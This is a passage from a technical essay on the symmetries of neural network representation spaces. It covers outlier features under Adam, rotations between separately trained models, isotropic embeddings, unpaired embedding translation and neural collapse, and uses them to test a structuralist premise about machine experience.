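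Rounding might still matter during training, so the researchers trained two more models. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applied the same fixed random rotation when it wrote to the stream and reversed it when it read. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write used its own random rotation. Both models learned as well as the baseline, and in both the stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. But in the shared model, the vectors had tails as heavy as the baseline's after a layer reversed the rotation. In the independent model, only small tails remained, mainly in early layers.

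In exact arithmetic, the shared model is the baseline recorded along different axes, so it mainly serves as a check on rounding. The independent model is more informative. It can compute the same functions as the baseline, but its layers no longer store their weights along common axes, and the outliers nearly disappear. The outliers therefore seem to require many layers that share the same axes. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed them to Adam, the rule that adjusted the weights, because it was the strongest remaining axis-dependent operation, but they allowed that some unidentified mechanism might also contribute.

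### Adam and the axes of the weights

Training computes a gradient, which lists the slope of the loss for each weight, and an optimizer uses it to update the weights. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a step proportional to the gradient. Adam also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients.

Suppose the first gradient is (3, 4). Ignoring signs and overall scale, SGD steps by (3, 4) and Adam by (1, 1), which points 8 degrees away from the gradient. If we rotate the axes so that the first axis lies along the gradient, the gradient becomes (5, 0). SGD then steps by (5, 0), which is the same step as before written in the new coordinates, but Adam steps by (1, 0), which now points along the gradient.

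Singh (2026) notes in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that Adam behaves the same if one reorders the axes or flips their signs. Adam therefore reduces a continuous symmetry to a finite one, the same symmetry that a layer of tanh neurons has. Singh trained copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The copies stayed equivalent under SGD. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their products W_QᵀW_K differed by 56%.

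Changes of scale can also alter what a network will learn, even when they preserve what it computes now. Kim rescaled pairs of matrices in a 123.8-million-parameter model, which barely altered its loss, and then resumed training. The model's final perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 3.78 higher than that of the untouched model.

A direct comparison of Adam with SGD supports the provisional verdict. In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, with several optimizers. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp (which also rescales each weight's step) and about 3 with SGD. But the SGD model also learned most slowly and predicted worst, so outliers might simply come with better performance. Kaul and colleagues therefore built OrthoAdam, which applies Adam's rule in rotated coordinates. It removed the outliers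 with no loss of performance. Used with a modified attention formula, it reduced the kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1.

It is less clear whether Adam needs the original axes to work well. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) cites evidence that Adam does worse on transformers, but not on ResNet image networks, when it rescales updates along rotated axes.

SOAP, another optimizer, avoids Adam's dependence on axes by running Adam's rule in axes that it derives from the gradients. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) reports that switching to SOAP greatly reduced outliers in a standard 125-million-parameter transformer, but the result depends on the design. In a variant with gated attention, SOAP scored 16.7, while AdamW (a common form of Adam) scored 28.8, or 16.0 with a larger stabilising constant. At seven billion parameters,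 a design without the standard normalisation layers kept its peak kurtosis below 10, while the ordinary design exceeded 600.

Muon, a newer alternative to Adam, factors the averaged gradient into two rotations and a list of strengths, then sets all the strengths to 1, which favours no axes. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried it on models with 1.4 billion parameters in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. Muon alone hardly reduced the outliers. The outliers disappeared only when the researchers also gave each normalisation layer a single gain and inserted a learned matrix next to the embeddings (the token vectors), which they still trained with Adam.

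The table compares the main results. The three works define kurtosis differently, so the last column gives each definition's value for a stream with no outliers.

| Work | Optimizers compared | Kurtosis | No outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaul and colleagues | Adam, SGD | 140, about 3 | 3 |
| *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* | AdamW, SOAP | 61.4, 5.1 | 1 |
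| Park and colleagues | Adam, Muon alone | 1,819, 1,575 | 0 |
| Park and colleagues | Adam, Muon with both other changes | 1,819, 0.04 | 0 |

Elhage et al. and Kaul et al. both removed the separate gains from models they trained with Adam, and the outliers remained. Park et al. kept the gains but used Adam only for the embeddings, and the outliers still remained. The simplest explanation is that the outliers have several sources, any one of which can be enough to produce them.

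These sources remain common. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 used Muon to pretrain them, but the usual recipe still uses AdamW for embeddings and output layers. Muon may also make little difference late in training. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), which fine-tuned existing models on eight tasks, Muon gave lower activation kurtosis than Adam on four tasks, slightly higher on two and about the same on two.

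### Outliers do not show in the similarity matrix

Adam privileges axes, but this does not break the symmetry that premise 4 needs, because a similarity matrix contains no axes. Suppose three inputs have the states (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), which vary only in the first coordinate. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), (1.41, 1.41) and (2.12, 2.12), which vary equally in both coordinates. The distances between the states are 1, 1 and 2 before and after the rotation, so exchanging the first and third states is an automorphism in both cases.

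*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* uses an identity that makes the point general. Let X be a table with one row per input and one column per coordinate. The matrix XXᵀ compares pairs of inputs, and XᵀX compares pairs of coordinates. The sum of the squared entries is the same for both matrices. A rotation doesn't change XXᵀ or the distances between inputs. In XᵀX, it moves some of this sum between the diagonal, where outlier coordinates show up, and the rest of the matrix. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) uses the same identity to explain why Adam concentrates variation in single coordinates while SOAP spreads it out.

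In practice the two matrices are not wholly independent. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the layer with the most extreme outliers was also the one where different inputs had nearly parallel states, with an average correlation above 0.8. But whether a coordinate is an outlier depends on how the states lie relative to the axes, and a quality space defined by distances doesn't include that information. It would matter only to someone who thinks that experience depends on which physical memory cells hold which numbers.

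Directions can also be privileged in a way that rotation preserves. Guda, in a LessWrong post about *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), uses the unembedding row of the model's predicted token as a reference direction. If we rotate the stream, this row rotates with it, so its relation to the states stays the same. Guda removed that direction, found the few remaining directions along which the states varied most, and scrambled them at every step while ten models generated text. This changed the first token in 64% of cases. When Guda scrambled twelve random directions instead, the text matched the original for about 23 tokens on average. So a trained network's weights treat directions differently, even if the vector space itself is the same in every direction.

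### Separately trained models

If training starts from random weights and the architecture favours no axes, two training runs should produce differently oriented streams. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested this on nine training runs of Pythia-70m, a 70-million-parameter language model with a 512-coordinate stream, and on a tiny transformer that checks whether brackets match.

The test used sparse autoencoders, small networks that each learn a dictionary of directions for one model's activations. The encoder identifies which few directions are present in an activation vector, and the decoder adds them up to rebuild the vector. McCann trained an autoencoder on one Pythia model and applied it to the others. From the third layer on, the explained variance was negative, so always guessing the average vector would have been more accurate than using the rebuilt vectors.

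The repair was a Procrustes alignment. Let A₁ and A₂ hold two models' states for the same inputs, one input per row, with the averages subtracted. The alignment finds the rotation R that makes A₂R as close as possible to A₁ in total squared distance. R can be computed directly as PQᵀ, where A₂ᵀA₁ = PSQᵀ, P and Qᵀ are rotations, and S is diagonal. A single batch of activations was enough to fit R. After this rotation, the old dictionary explained 85 to 99% of the variance in the other Pythia models.

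These rotations looked uniformly random. Their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, close to the 32.00 expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions, and their angles had the expected distribution. They were not close to permutations either. The nearest permutation was only about 7% closer than the identity, as would be expected from searching all permutations for the one nearest a random matrix. This is a little surprising, since Adam's axes might be expected to favour permutations. But ten shared axes out of 512 would change the distance by only about 1%, so the rotations could look random overall even if a few outlier coordinates were shared.

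The orientation also drifts within a single training run. McCann compared an early and a late checkpoint of one Pythia model and found a rotation between them about half as far from the identity as those between separate models. Applying this rotation raised the explained variance from −0.86 to 0.73.

These results do not fully support McCann's conclusion that the models compute the same function up to a rotation. In the bracket model, random noise with the right mean and covariance scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on the same reconstruction test. A high score therefore shows that the rotated states have roughly the right overall shape, but not that each input lands in the right place. A stricter test measures whether a dictionary direction becomes active on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, which is a real improvement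 but far from a perfect match.

One finding is also hard to reconcile with random rotation. When McCann trained a separate dictionary on each Pythia model, the best-matching decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 before any alignment. A random rotation should have turned those directions too, and among a few thousand random directions in 512 dimensions, the best match would typically have a cosine below 0.2. The dictionaries may have started from the same values, and many of their directions may have barely moved during training.

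### A rotation between two models is not an automorphism of either

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the rotation fitted perfectly. Here are two imaginary models whose streams differ by a quarter turn:

| Input | State in model 1 | State in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| b | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) |
| c | (3, 3) | (−3, 3) |

The distances ab, ac and bc are 2.24, 3.61 and 3.16 in both models. The two similarity matrices are identical, even though a dictionary of directions for model 1 would fail on model 2. Because the three distances differ, the identity is the matrices' only automorphism. The quarter turn maps a's state in one model to a's state in the other, not to b's.

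For real models, the similarity matrices agree only to the extent that the fit is good, and the correlations of 0.25 to 0.44 suggest that the fit misses a good deal. But even a perfect fit would not support premise 4. On a structuralist view, the two models would then have the same quality space, if they had one at all, in different coordinates. Neuroscientists use the same kind of fit to compare human brains, and nobody infers from it that a person's red and green are interchangeable.

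A search for an automorphism compares a model with itself. Procrustes alignment assumes that we know which state goes with which input, but here we shuffle the inputs and check whether some rotation, perhaps with a shift, maps the shuffled states exactly onto the originals. The example has three inputs, so there are five shuffles to try besides the identity, and all five fail.

If the structure includes a state's effects as well as its distances, the requirement is even stricter. The weights must then stay fixed, so they can't be counter-rotated to cancel R. At the last step, for example, R would have to map the unembedding row of every token, in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, to some token's row. That would require a language whose words could be systematically swapped without changing any of their patterns of use.

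### The causal inner product

Normalisation gives some reason to use ordinary distance in the stream, but that reason does not apply at the final step. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch start from that step in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). Let h be the final state after normalisation and u the unembedding row of some token. The token's score is the inner product of h and u. For any invertible matrix A, replacing h with Ah and every u with (A⁻¹)ᵀu leaves all the scores the same. Since A may stretch some directions and shrink others, the model's predictions do not determine the distances between its final states.

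Park, Choe and Veitch propose choosing an inner product based on what directions mean. Some concepts can vary independently, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it refers to a man or a woman. They call an inner product causal if it makes the directions of such concepts perpendicular. Under further assumptions, they estimate it from Σ, the covariance matrix of the unembedding rows across the vocabulary. The inner product of two token directions u and v is then uᵀΣ⁻¹v, and the corresponding squared distance between two final states is (h₁ − h₂)ᵀΣ(h₁ − h₂).

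Replacing h₁ with h₂ changes each token's score, and the square of this distance is the variance of those changes over the vocabulary. Two states are therefore far apart when they rank the possible next tokens very differently. The distance doesn't depend on the matrix A, because A doesn't affect the scores.

As with rescaled neurons, an automorphism can depend on the choice of measure. For example, a vocabulary of four tokens with the rows (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) gives a Σ with 2 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If three states lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the second and third are both 1 away from the first in ordinary distance, so exchanging them is an automorphism. In causal distance they are 1.41 and 0.71 away, so exchanging them is no longer an automorphism.

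There are good reasons not to treat this as the true geometry of the stream. The evidence from perpendicular concepts is weaker than it looks, because in thousands of dimensions almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular under many different inner products. The estimate also gives every token equal weight, so a rare fragment of computer code counts as much as the word "red". Weighting tokens by frequency would produce different distances. Finally, the freedom to stretch exists only after the last normalisation. In earlier layers, Σ measures how a state would affect the output if the model stopped there and read it out, which may have little to do with how the next layer uses it.

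Under causal distance, two states are alike when they favour the same next tokens. This raises a more basic difficulty for a structuralist about experience, because if a machine had experiences of red and orange, their resemblance would depend partly on which word fragments an engineer had chosen for its vocabulary.

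## Text and image embeddings spread evenly in every direction

An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole item, such as a sentence or a photograph. Search engines use embeddings to find documents that resemble a query, so engineers choose the measure of similarity in advance. They usually choose the cosine, which is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

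Many engineers want embeddings to be isotropic, or spread evenly in every direction. Researchers use the word for three different properties, and only one of them is a symmetry. The difference matters for premise 4, the claim that machines' activation spaces have many automorphisms, because a cloud of points with no preferred direction seems like the best example of such a space.

### Equal variance without symmetry

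The weakest form of even spread is an average cosine near zero between randomly chosen items. The points (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) meet this condition if we draw pairs with replacement, even though they spread much farther along one axis than the other. A stricter form is equal variance in every direction. The strictest is that every rotation leaves the whole distribution unchanged, as it does for a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions.

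Seven points in a plane can have equal variance in every direction without being symmetric. Suppose three form a triangle of radius 1, with corners at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and the other four form a square of radius 2 around the same centre, with corners at 10, 100, 190 and 280 degrees. For a regular polygon with n corners at radius r, the squared positions of the corners along any direction through the centre add up to nr²/2. The triangle therefore contributes 1.5 and the square 8, so the variance is 9.5/7, or about 1.36, in every direction.

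A rotation or reflection that maps the seven points onto themselves must keep each point's distance from the centre, so it must map the triangle and the square each to itself. The triangle allows turns of 120 and 240 degrees and the square allows turns of 90, 180 and 270, so they share none. The triangle's mirror lines lie at 0, 60 and 120 degrees and the square's at 10, 55, 100 and 145, so they share no reflection either. Any rearrangement of the points that preserves all the distances between them must come from such a motion, so the identity is the only automorphism. Turning the square back by 10 degrees would introduce one reflection without changing the variance.

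A distribution, which specifies how densely points fall in each region, can have full rotational symmetry even though the points drawn from it do not. If we draw a thousand points from a Gaussian and rotate them, they land in the gaps between their old positions. Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) note in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* that the distances between points in a random sample from a continuous distribution are almost surely all different. The sample's only automorphism is therefore the identity, even when the distribution has infinitely many automorphisms.

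### The narrow cone

The embeddings of ordinary language models are far from isotropic. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) recounts the early findings. In 2018, Mu and Viswanath found that trained word vectors share one dominant direction, and in 2019 Ethayarajh found similar anisotropy across the layers of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. The vectors occupied a narrow cone, so even unrelated words had high cosine similarity. Researchers disagreed about the cause. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) mentions two possible causes, the disproportionate influence of rare tokens during training and the kind of attention a model uses. Others blamed word frequency or a few "rogue dimensions", which resemble the outlier coordinates in the residual stream.

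Recent measurements still find language model vectors clustered in a narrow cone. According to *Lost in State Space* (2026), averaged BERT vectors have a mean pairwise cosine of about 0.99, and the internal states of Mamba-130M, a small language model with a different design, reach 0.9999. *Kronecker Embeddings* measured six recent large models and found GPT-OSS-120B about 60 times more anisotropic than the next most anisotropic model.

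Models built to produce embeddings spread them more widely. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that contrastive training, which pushes unrelated texts apart, increases isotropy, but that the best amount of isotropy depends on the task. In the five text encoders compared in Dar's *mini-vec2vec* (2025), the average vector was still 30 to 70% as long as a typical vector. For vectors of length 1, the average cosine between pairs is the square of that ratio, so it would be about 0.1 to 0.5.

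The shared direction of embeddings in a narrow cone affects the automorphisms only if we build the quality space from cosines. If we slide the seven points ten units to the right, their average cosine rises to 0.98, but the distances between them stay the same, and so do the automorphisms that preserve those distances.

### LeJEPA and the Gaussian target

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns by predicting the embedding of one view of an image, such as a crop, from the embedding of another view. The easiest way to succeed is to give every image the same embedding, and engineers have used various tricks to prevent this collapse. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) replaces these tricks with one requirement, that the embeddings follow an isotropic Gaussian.

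Balestriero and LeCun favour an even spread because nobody knows in advance what an embedding will be used for. Suppose someone later fits a linear predictor to embeddings with two coordinates. The uncertainty of each coefficient is inversely proportional to the variance of its coordinate. With variances of 1 and 1, the two uncertainties add up to 2. With variances of 1.5 and 0.5, which have the same total, they add up to 2.67. Equal variances are therefore the safest choice. For predictors that average over nearby examples, Balestriero and LeCun prove that only a Gaussian distribution minimises a measure of bias, under some regularity conditions.

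LeJEPA enforces this target by projecting each batch of embeddings onto random directions, redrawn at every training step, and penalising any difference between the distribution of the resulting numbers and a standard bell curve. This works in principle because a distribution is an isotropic Gaussian exactly when all its one-dimensional projections are standard bell curves. With a large vision transformer and a simple classifier on top, LeJEPA reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet-1k, a standard test with a thousand categories. On a ten-category version, about 50 architectures all scored between 91.5 and 95%.

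Despite those results, Das and Chaudhari (2026) found in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* that the embeddings don't reach the target. One problem is that the penalty is weak. The researchers took batches of 256 vectors in 64 dimensions, confined them to 48 dimensions and adjusted them to minimise the penalty. Every batch passed the penalty's statistical test for isotropy. With only 32 dimensions, 90% still passed.

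The other problem is that the rest of the training works against symmetry. LeJEPA pulls together the embeddings of different views of one image, and for a given disagreement in direction, the loss grows with the square of the embeddings' length. Training can reduce this loss by giving short embeddings to ambiguous images, whose views disagree most. Length then depends on direction, whereas the two are independent in an isotropic Gaussian. On a hundred-category test, LeJEPA's penalty gave 78.9% accuracy. A stricter penalty that also required length and direction to be independent gave 80.0%, and removing that requirement raised accuracy to 81.0%. In this comparison, then, the encoders did better without full rotational symmetry.

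If a future version matched the target distribution exactly, and the quality space were that whole continuous distribution, premise 4 would be true of that model. But a camera of fixed resolution can produce only finitely many digital images, because their pixel values are whole numbers. The embeddings of those images would be a finite set, and no finite set with a point away from the centre is unchanged by every rotation. So a structuralist who counts only states that some input could produce would still not find this symmetry.

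### Translating without a dictionary

An experiment on computer security provides a better test of the clouds that real models produce. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, imagined a thief who steals a database of text embeddings but has neither the texts nor the encoder that produced them. Their method, vec2vec, translates the stolen vectors into the space of a familiar encoder. It trains small networks to translate in both directions through a shared space, and the translations must meet four conditions:

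1. Other networks, trained to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, cannot do so.
2. A vector that enters the shared space and returns to its own space comes back unchanged.
3. A vector that goes to the other encoder's space and back also comes back unchanged.
4. Translation preserves the inner products between vectors.

None of these conditions uses information about which vectors represent the same text, and the two encoders processed separate sets of a million passages each. Jha and colleagues then translated the embeddings of new texts and checked how often the nearest genuine embedding belonged to the same text. The first four rows below cover encoders built on different underlying models.

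| Texts or encoders | Candidates | Correct matches |
|---|---|---|
| Passages like those in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| To or from CLIP, trained on both images and text | 8,192 | 0–72% |
| Encoders built on the same model (BERT) | 8,192 | 99–100% |

The last row is less impressive than it looks, because the untranslated vectors already matched 99 to 100% of the time. The method was also unstable. Only 3 of 15 training runs between encoders built on different models reached 80% accuracy within a fixed time, compared with 14 of 15 for related encoders. In another test, the method matched only 1% of texts when one side had 10,000 embeddings instead of a million.

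Dar found a simpler and more reliable way to do the same thing. The method sorts each encoder's embeddings into about 20 clusters, computes the similarities among their centres, and looks for the pairing of clusters that makes the two encoders' similarity matrices agree best. It then uses Procrustes alignment on those pairs to get an initial rotation, which it refines. With 60,000 texts and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, it matched 96 to 100% of texts for every pair of encoders.

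### Why a symmetric cloud would defeat translation

Let T be the correct translation, and suppose that some rotation S leaves the first encoder's cloud unchanged. Applying S and then T gives nearly every text the vector of a different text. This wrong translation still meets all four of vec2vec's conditions, because S is reversible and preserves the cloud's shape and all inner products, so training provides no basis for choosing T over it. If the cloud had k such symmetries, counting the identity, we would expect about one successful run in k to find T. If every rotation were a symmetry, we would not expect to find T however many times we restarted training.

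Unstable training explains the 3 successes in 15 better than a symmetry of this kind does, because Dar used the same encoders and succeeded in nearly every run. Even Dar's rare failures matched about 90% of texts, whereas a run that had settled on a symmetric copy would have matched almost none.

Syrota and colleagues formalised this reasoning in a theorem. When two models assign the same distances to the data, unpaired samples determine the translation between them if and only if the identity is the only symmetry that preserves both the distances and the density of the data. They tested this on artificial points on a sphere. Their matching procedure recovered a known rotation to within 5 degrees when the points clustered around three unequal centres, but it failed when the points were uniform or clustered around one centre, however many landmarks it used. They also proved that symmetric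 densities are the exception, in the sense that an arbitrarily small change can remove a density's symmetry but a sufficiently small change cannot make an asymmetric density symmetric.

Syrota and colleagues found a near-symmetry in CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces. Flipping every photograph from left to right hardly changes the collection. They aligned image models that compress a picture into a vector and rebuild it, and their method succeeded in 28 of 35 attempts. In the failures, it matched at least 87% of faces to their own mirror images. An exact symmetry should have made about half the attempts fail, so small differences between faces and their reflections were usually enough to find the right alignment. This near-symmetry is the closest thing to an automorphism in any of these embeddings, and it comes from the subject matter of the photographs rather than from the models.

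The choice of distance also matters. For two differently designed models of clothing pictures, even a rotation fitted to the correct pairs matched only 7% of images correctly. Syrota and colleagues matched 87% without using any pairs, by defining distance as how much the rebuilt picture changes along the path from one vector to another. Success with rotations therefore depends on the two encoders already placing the same items at similar ordinary distances from each other, as Dar's text encoders largely did.

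### Do models converge on one geometry?

Jha and colleagues based vec2vec on the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis holds that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus about what models converge to.

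In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove a version of the hypothesis under idealised conditions. They show that an image encoder and a text encoder that learn from pairs of views relating the same scenes end up with the same embedding up to a rotation. Finding that rotation requires finer irregularities in the embeddings than averages and variances, because the variance is equal in every direction. Using unpaired images and captions, they found that their text encoder helped put the right category among the top five for 64% of images on a hundred-category test, compared with at most 56% for earlier language models. The embeddings must therefore have kept some irregularity, even though they trained this encoder with LeJEPA's objective, which has a symmetric target.

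Critics doubt that models agree as widely as the usual similarity scores suggest. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can get higher scores for purely statistical reasons. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with those from shuffled data, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared. Models still agreed about which items are near neighbours, but not about how far apart those neighbours are. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction may have removed the global trend, because it dealt with the highest score over many layers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so some of the agreement comes from shared architecture.

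Two models can share a geometry whether or not it is symmetric, so this dispute bears on premise 4 only indirectly, through the question of which relations belong in the structure. A structuralist who wanted different machines to have the same quality space might keep only the neighbour relations they share, but discarding distances can create automorphisms. If we record only the nearest neighbour of each of the seven points, the corners at 0 and 10 degrees are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are those at 120 and 100. Either pair can swap its members, and the two pairs can trade places, so there are eight automorphisms, whereas the distances allowed only one. A record of ten neighbours for each of several thousand texts would be much harder to rearrange, but it would still contain less information than the distances.

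### Items that are nearly interchangeable

Successful translation rules out exact symmetries that move most of a cloud of embeddings, but it is much weaker evidence against symmetries that swap a few items and leave the rest in place. An exact swap of this kind is still very unlikely. For two items at different positions to trade places, every other item would have to be equally far from both, and so lie on the flat surface halfway between them. Thousands of embeddings that vary in every direction cannot all lie on that surface.

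However, exchanging two items that are 0.01 apart nearly preserves the geometry, since it changes no other distance by more than 0.01. Two paraphrases of one sentence might be this close, and a test on 8,192 assorted passages would rarely have to tell such a pair apart. Medical records probably resemble one another more, and vec2vec did badly on them, but they also differed from its training texts, so either or both of these problems could explain the low scores. After Dar removed the shared average, the cosine between a translated vector and its target was only about 0.5 to 0.7, so small symmetries could also have gone undetected there.

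Items that are far apart can also be nearly interchangeable. In a Gaussian cloud with 768 dimensions, a common size for text embeddings, the distance between two random items typically differs from the average by only about 2.5%. Every permutation of a few hundred such items would roughly preserve the distances between them, although only the identity permutation would preserve them exactly. Real texts form clusters, so their distances vary more. But in an embedding close to LeJEPA's target, whether two items were interchangeable would depend on whether the rest of the system could register differences in distance of a few per cent.

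## Image classifiers whose categories are equally far apart

Image classifiers come much closer than the embedding models above to having an exact symmetry that moves most of their points. A classifier assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "cat" and "truck", and the usual training method pushes the classes towards positions that are all equally far apart. If ten classes reach such positions, any two can be swapped without changing the distances between classes.

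### Neural collapse

A classifier's last hidden layer turns an image into an activation vector. The network scores each class by taking the inner product of this vector with that class's weight vector, usually adding a constant, and picks the class with the highest score. The loss keeps falling even after the network classifies every training image correctly, because the gap between the correct class's score and the others can still grow.

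Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this late phase. They trained 480 networks of three designs on seven standard collections of images, with equally many images in each class, and found four changes that they called neural collapse:

1. The activation vectors of a class's training images shrink towards a single point, the class average.
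2. Measured from their common centre, the class averages approach equal lengths and make equal angles with one another.
3. Each class's weight vector comes to point the same way as its class average.
4. The network comes to choose whichever class has the nearest average.

The second change determines the angle. C vectors of length 1, measured from their common centre, add up to zero. The squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1) cos θ, where θ is the angle between any two of them, so cos θ must be −1/(C − 1). Three classes form an equilateral triangle, with a cosine of −1/2. For ten classes the cosine is −1/9, the angle is about 96 degrees, and every pair is 1.49 apart. All 10! = 3,628,800 reorderings of the classes preserve these distances and are therefore automorphisms, so the ten classes form a single orbit.

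The symmetry survives even if the structure includes how a state affects the next step, whereas a symmetry in a language model almost certainly would not. A collapsed classifier's weight vectors point the same way as its class averages, so a rotation that exchanges the averages for cats and trucks also exchanges their weight vectors. Papyan and colleagues observe that no two classes in a collapsed classifier are easier to confuse than any other two. The classes still differ outside this layer, since earlier layers process cats and trucks differently and a driverless car might respond to them differently.

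The labels explain much of this equal spacing. The label for a photograph of a car is a list with a 1 for "car" and a 0 for every other class, so trucks and frogs count as equally unlike cars. Theorists usually study collapse in a simplified model in which each image's activation vector can take any value. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) points out that the loss in this model doesn't depend on the images. If the classes have equal sizes, reordering them leaves the problem unchanged, and the best solution has the same symmetry.

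### How close trained networks come

Ten classes can have an average cosine of −1/9 without being equally spaced. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) proves that any C vectors that are equally long when measured from their common centre have an average cosine of −1/(C − 1). Each corner of a square has a cosine of 0 with its two neighbours and −1 with the opposite corner, so the average is −1/3. The four equidistant corners of a tetrahedron have the same average, even though the tetrahedron has 24 automorphisms and the square has only 8. Papyan and colleagues avoided this problem by also measuring how much the cosines varied from pair to pair, and found that this variation fell towards zero.

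In practice, the spacing between classes never becomes exactly equal. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, trained small image networks about 3,900 times, and the measures of collapse usually levelled off above zero. In a test modelled on the original study, their measure of uneven spacing fell by 63% with SGD. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) gives one reason for the shortfall. If only the size of the classifier's weights is penalised, training can keep reducing the loss by shrinking those weights and enlarging the activation vectors, without spacing the classes equally. A real classifier's only exact automorphism is therefore almost certainly the identity, although collapse gives it millions of approximate ones.

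New images also spread out more than training images do. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) found that a standard network collapsed on its CIFAR-10 training images but not on its test images. The occupied states include those that new images produce, so they form ten clouds of points, which may differ in shape.

Even the training images keep some of their differences. Yang and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five, in pairs such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a network until the five merged classes had collapsed by the usual measures. They then looked for two clusters within each merged class. The clusters matched the original classes so well that a simple classifier trained on them reached 93% accuracy on test images, about as good as a network trained on all ten labels. The clusters were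 still visible after 1,000 passes through the data. Small distances within each merged class still separated the original classes, so whether the five merged classes count as interchangeable depends on whether the structure includes such small distances.

### Unequal, related and very numerous classes

If some classes have more training images than others, the ordinary loss counts them more heavily and the spacing becomes uneven. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, review earlier proofs that, in the simplified model, a large enough imbalance makes the weight vectors of the small classes merge into one. With a milder imbalance between five large and five small classes, we expect that large classes could be swapped only with each other, and small classes likewise, which leaves 5! × 5! = 14,400 automorphisms. Li and colleagues prove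 that equal spacing returns if the loss is averaged first within each class and then across classes. The size of the automorphism group can therefore depend on the number of training images in each class and on how the loss is averaged.

Classes can also be unevenly spaced because some are harder to tell apart. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports classifiers whose weight vectors have nearly equal lengths but unequal angles between them. The vectors for easy classes are farther from the others.

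Similarities between classes may affect a network's representations mainly early in training. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained transformers on a toy language with eight labels, each combining one of two colours with one of four shapes. After 30 passes through the data, the similarity of two inputs' activation vectors depended on how many attributes the inputs shared, so a red circle was closer to a red square than to a blue square. After 10,000 passes, it depended mostly on whether the inputs had the same label. The largest models showed both phases most clearly.

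The early ideal pattern has 4! × 2! = 48 automorphisms, because we can permute the four shapes and exchange the two colours. The late one has 8! = 40,320, because we can reorder the eight labels in any way. The 48 automorphisms are enough to carry any label to any other, so the labels form a single orbit in both patterns. Neither pattern determines which label is the red circle, and only the early one preserves which labels share a colour or a shape. Earlier layers can keep these similarities after the last layer has lost them, so a structuralist who looked there would find fewer automorphisms.

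Language models are classifiers with one class for each possible next token, but they violate all the usual conditions for collapse. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four: few enough classes, equal class sizes, unambiguous labels, and training until the loss is nearly zero. The number of classes matters because a space of d dimensions has room for at most d + 1 equidistant points. Wu and Papyan's models had 29,233 possible tokens and at most 1,024 dimensions. Token frequencies are also very unequal, and the same words can be followed by different tokens. In the children's stories that Wu and Papyan used, a comma follows "Once upon a time" only about three quarters of the time. In larger models trained for longer, the average states for different tokens were spread more evenly over a sphere, but they could not all be equidistant.

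The states that precede the same token also don't shrink to a point in language models. Abrahao examined 14 language models and found that differences among these states accounted for 79 to 91% of the total variance in 13 of them and 69% in the other. He argues that a language model needs this variation because it carries information about the context. The large automorphism group of a collapsed image classifier is therefore poor evidence about the symmetries of language models.

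### Recovering digits from relations

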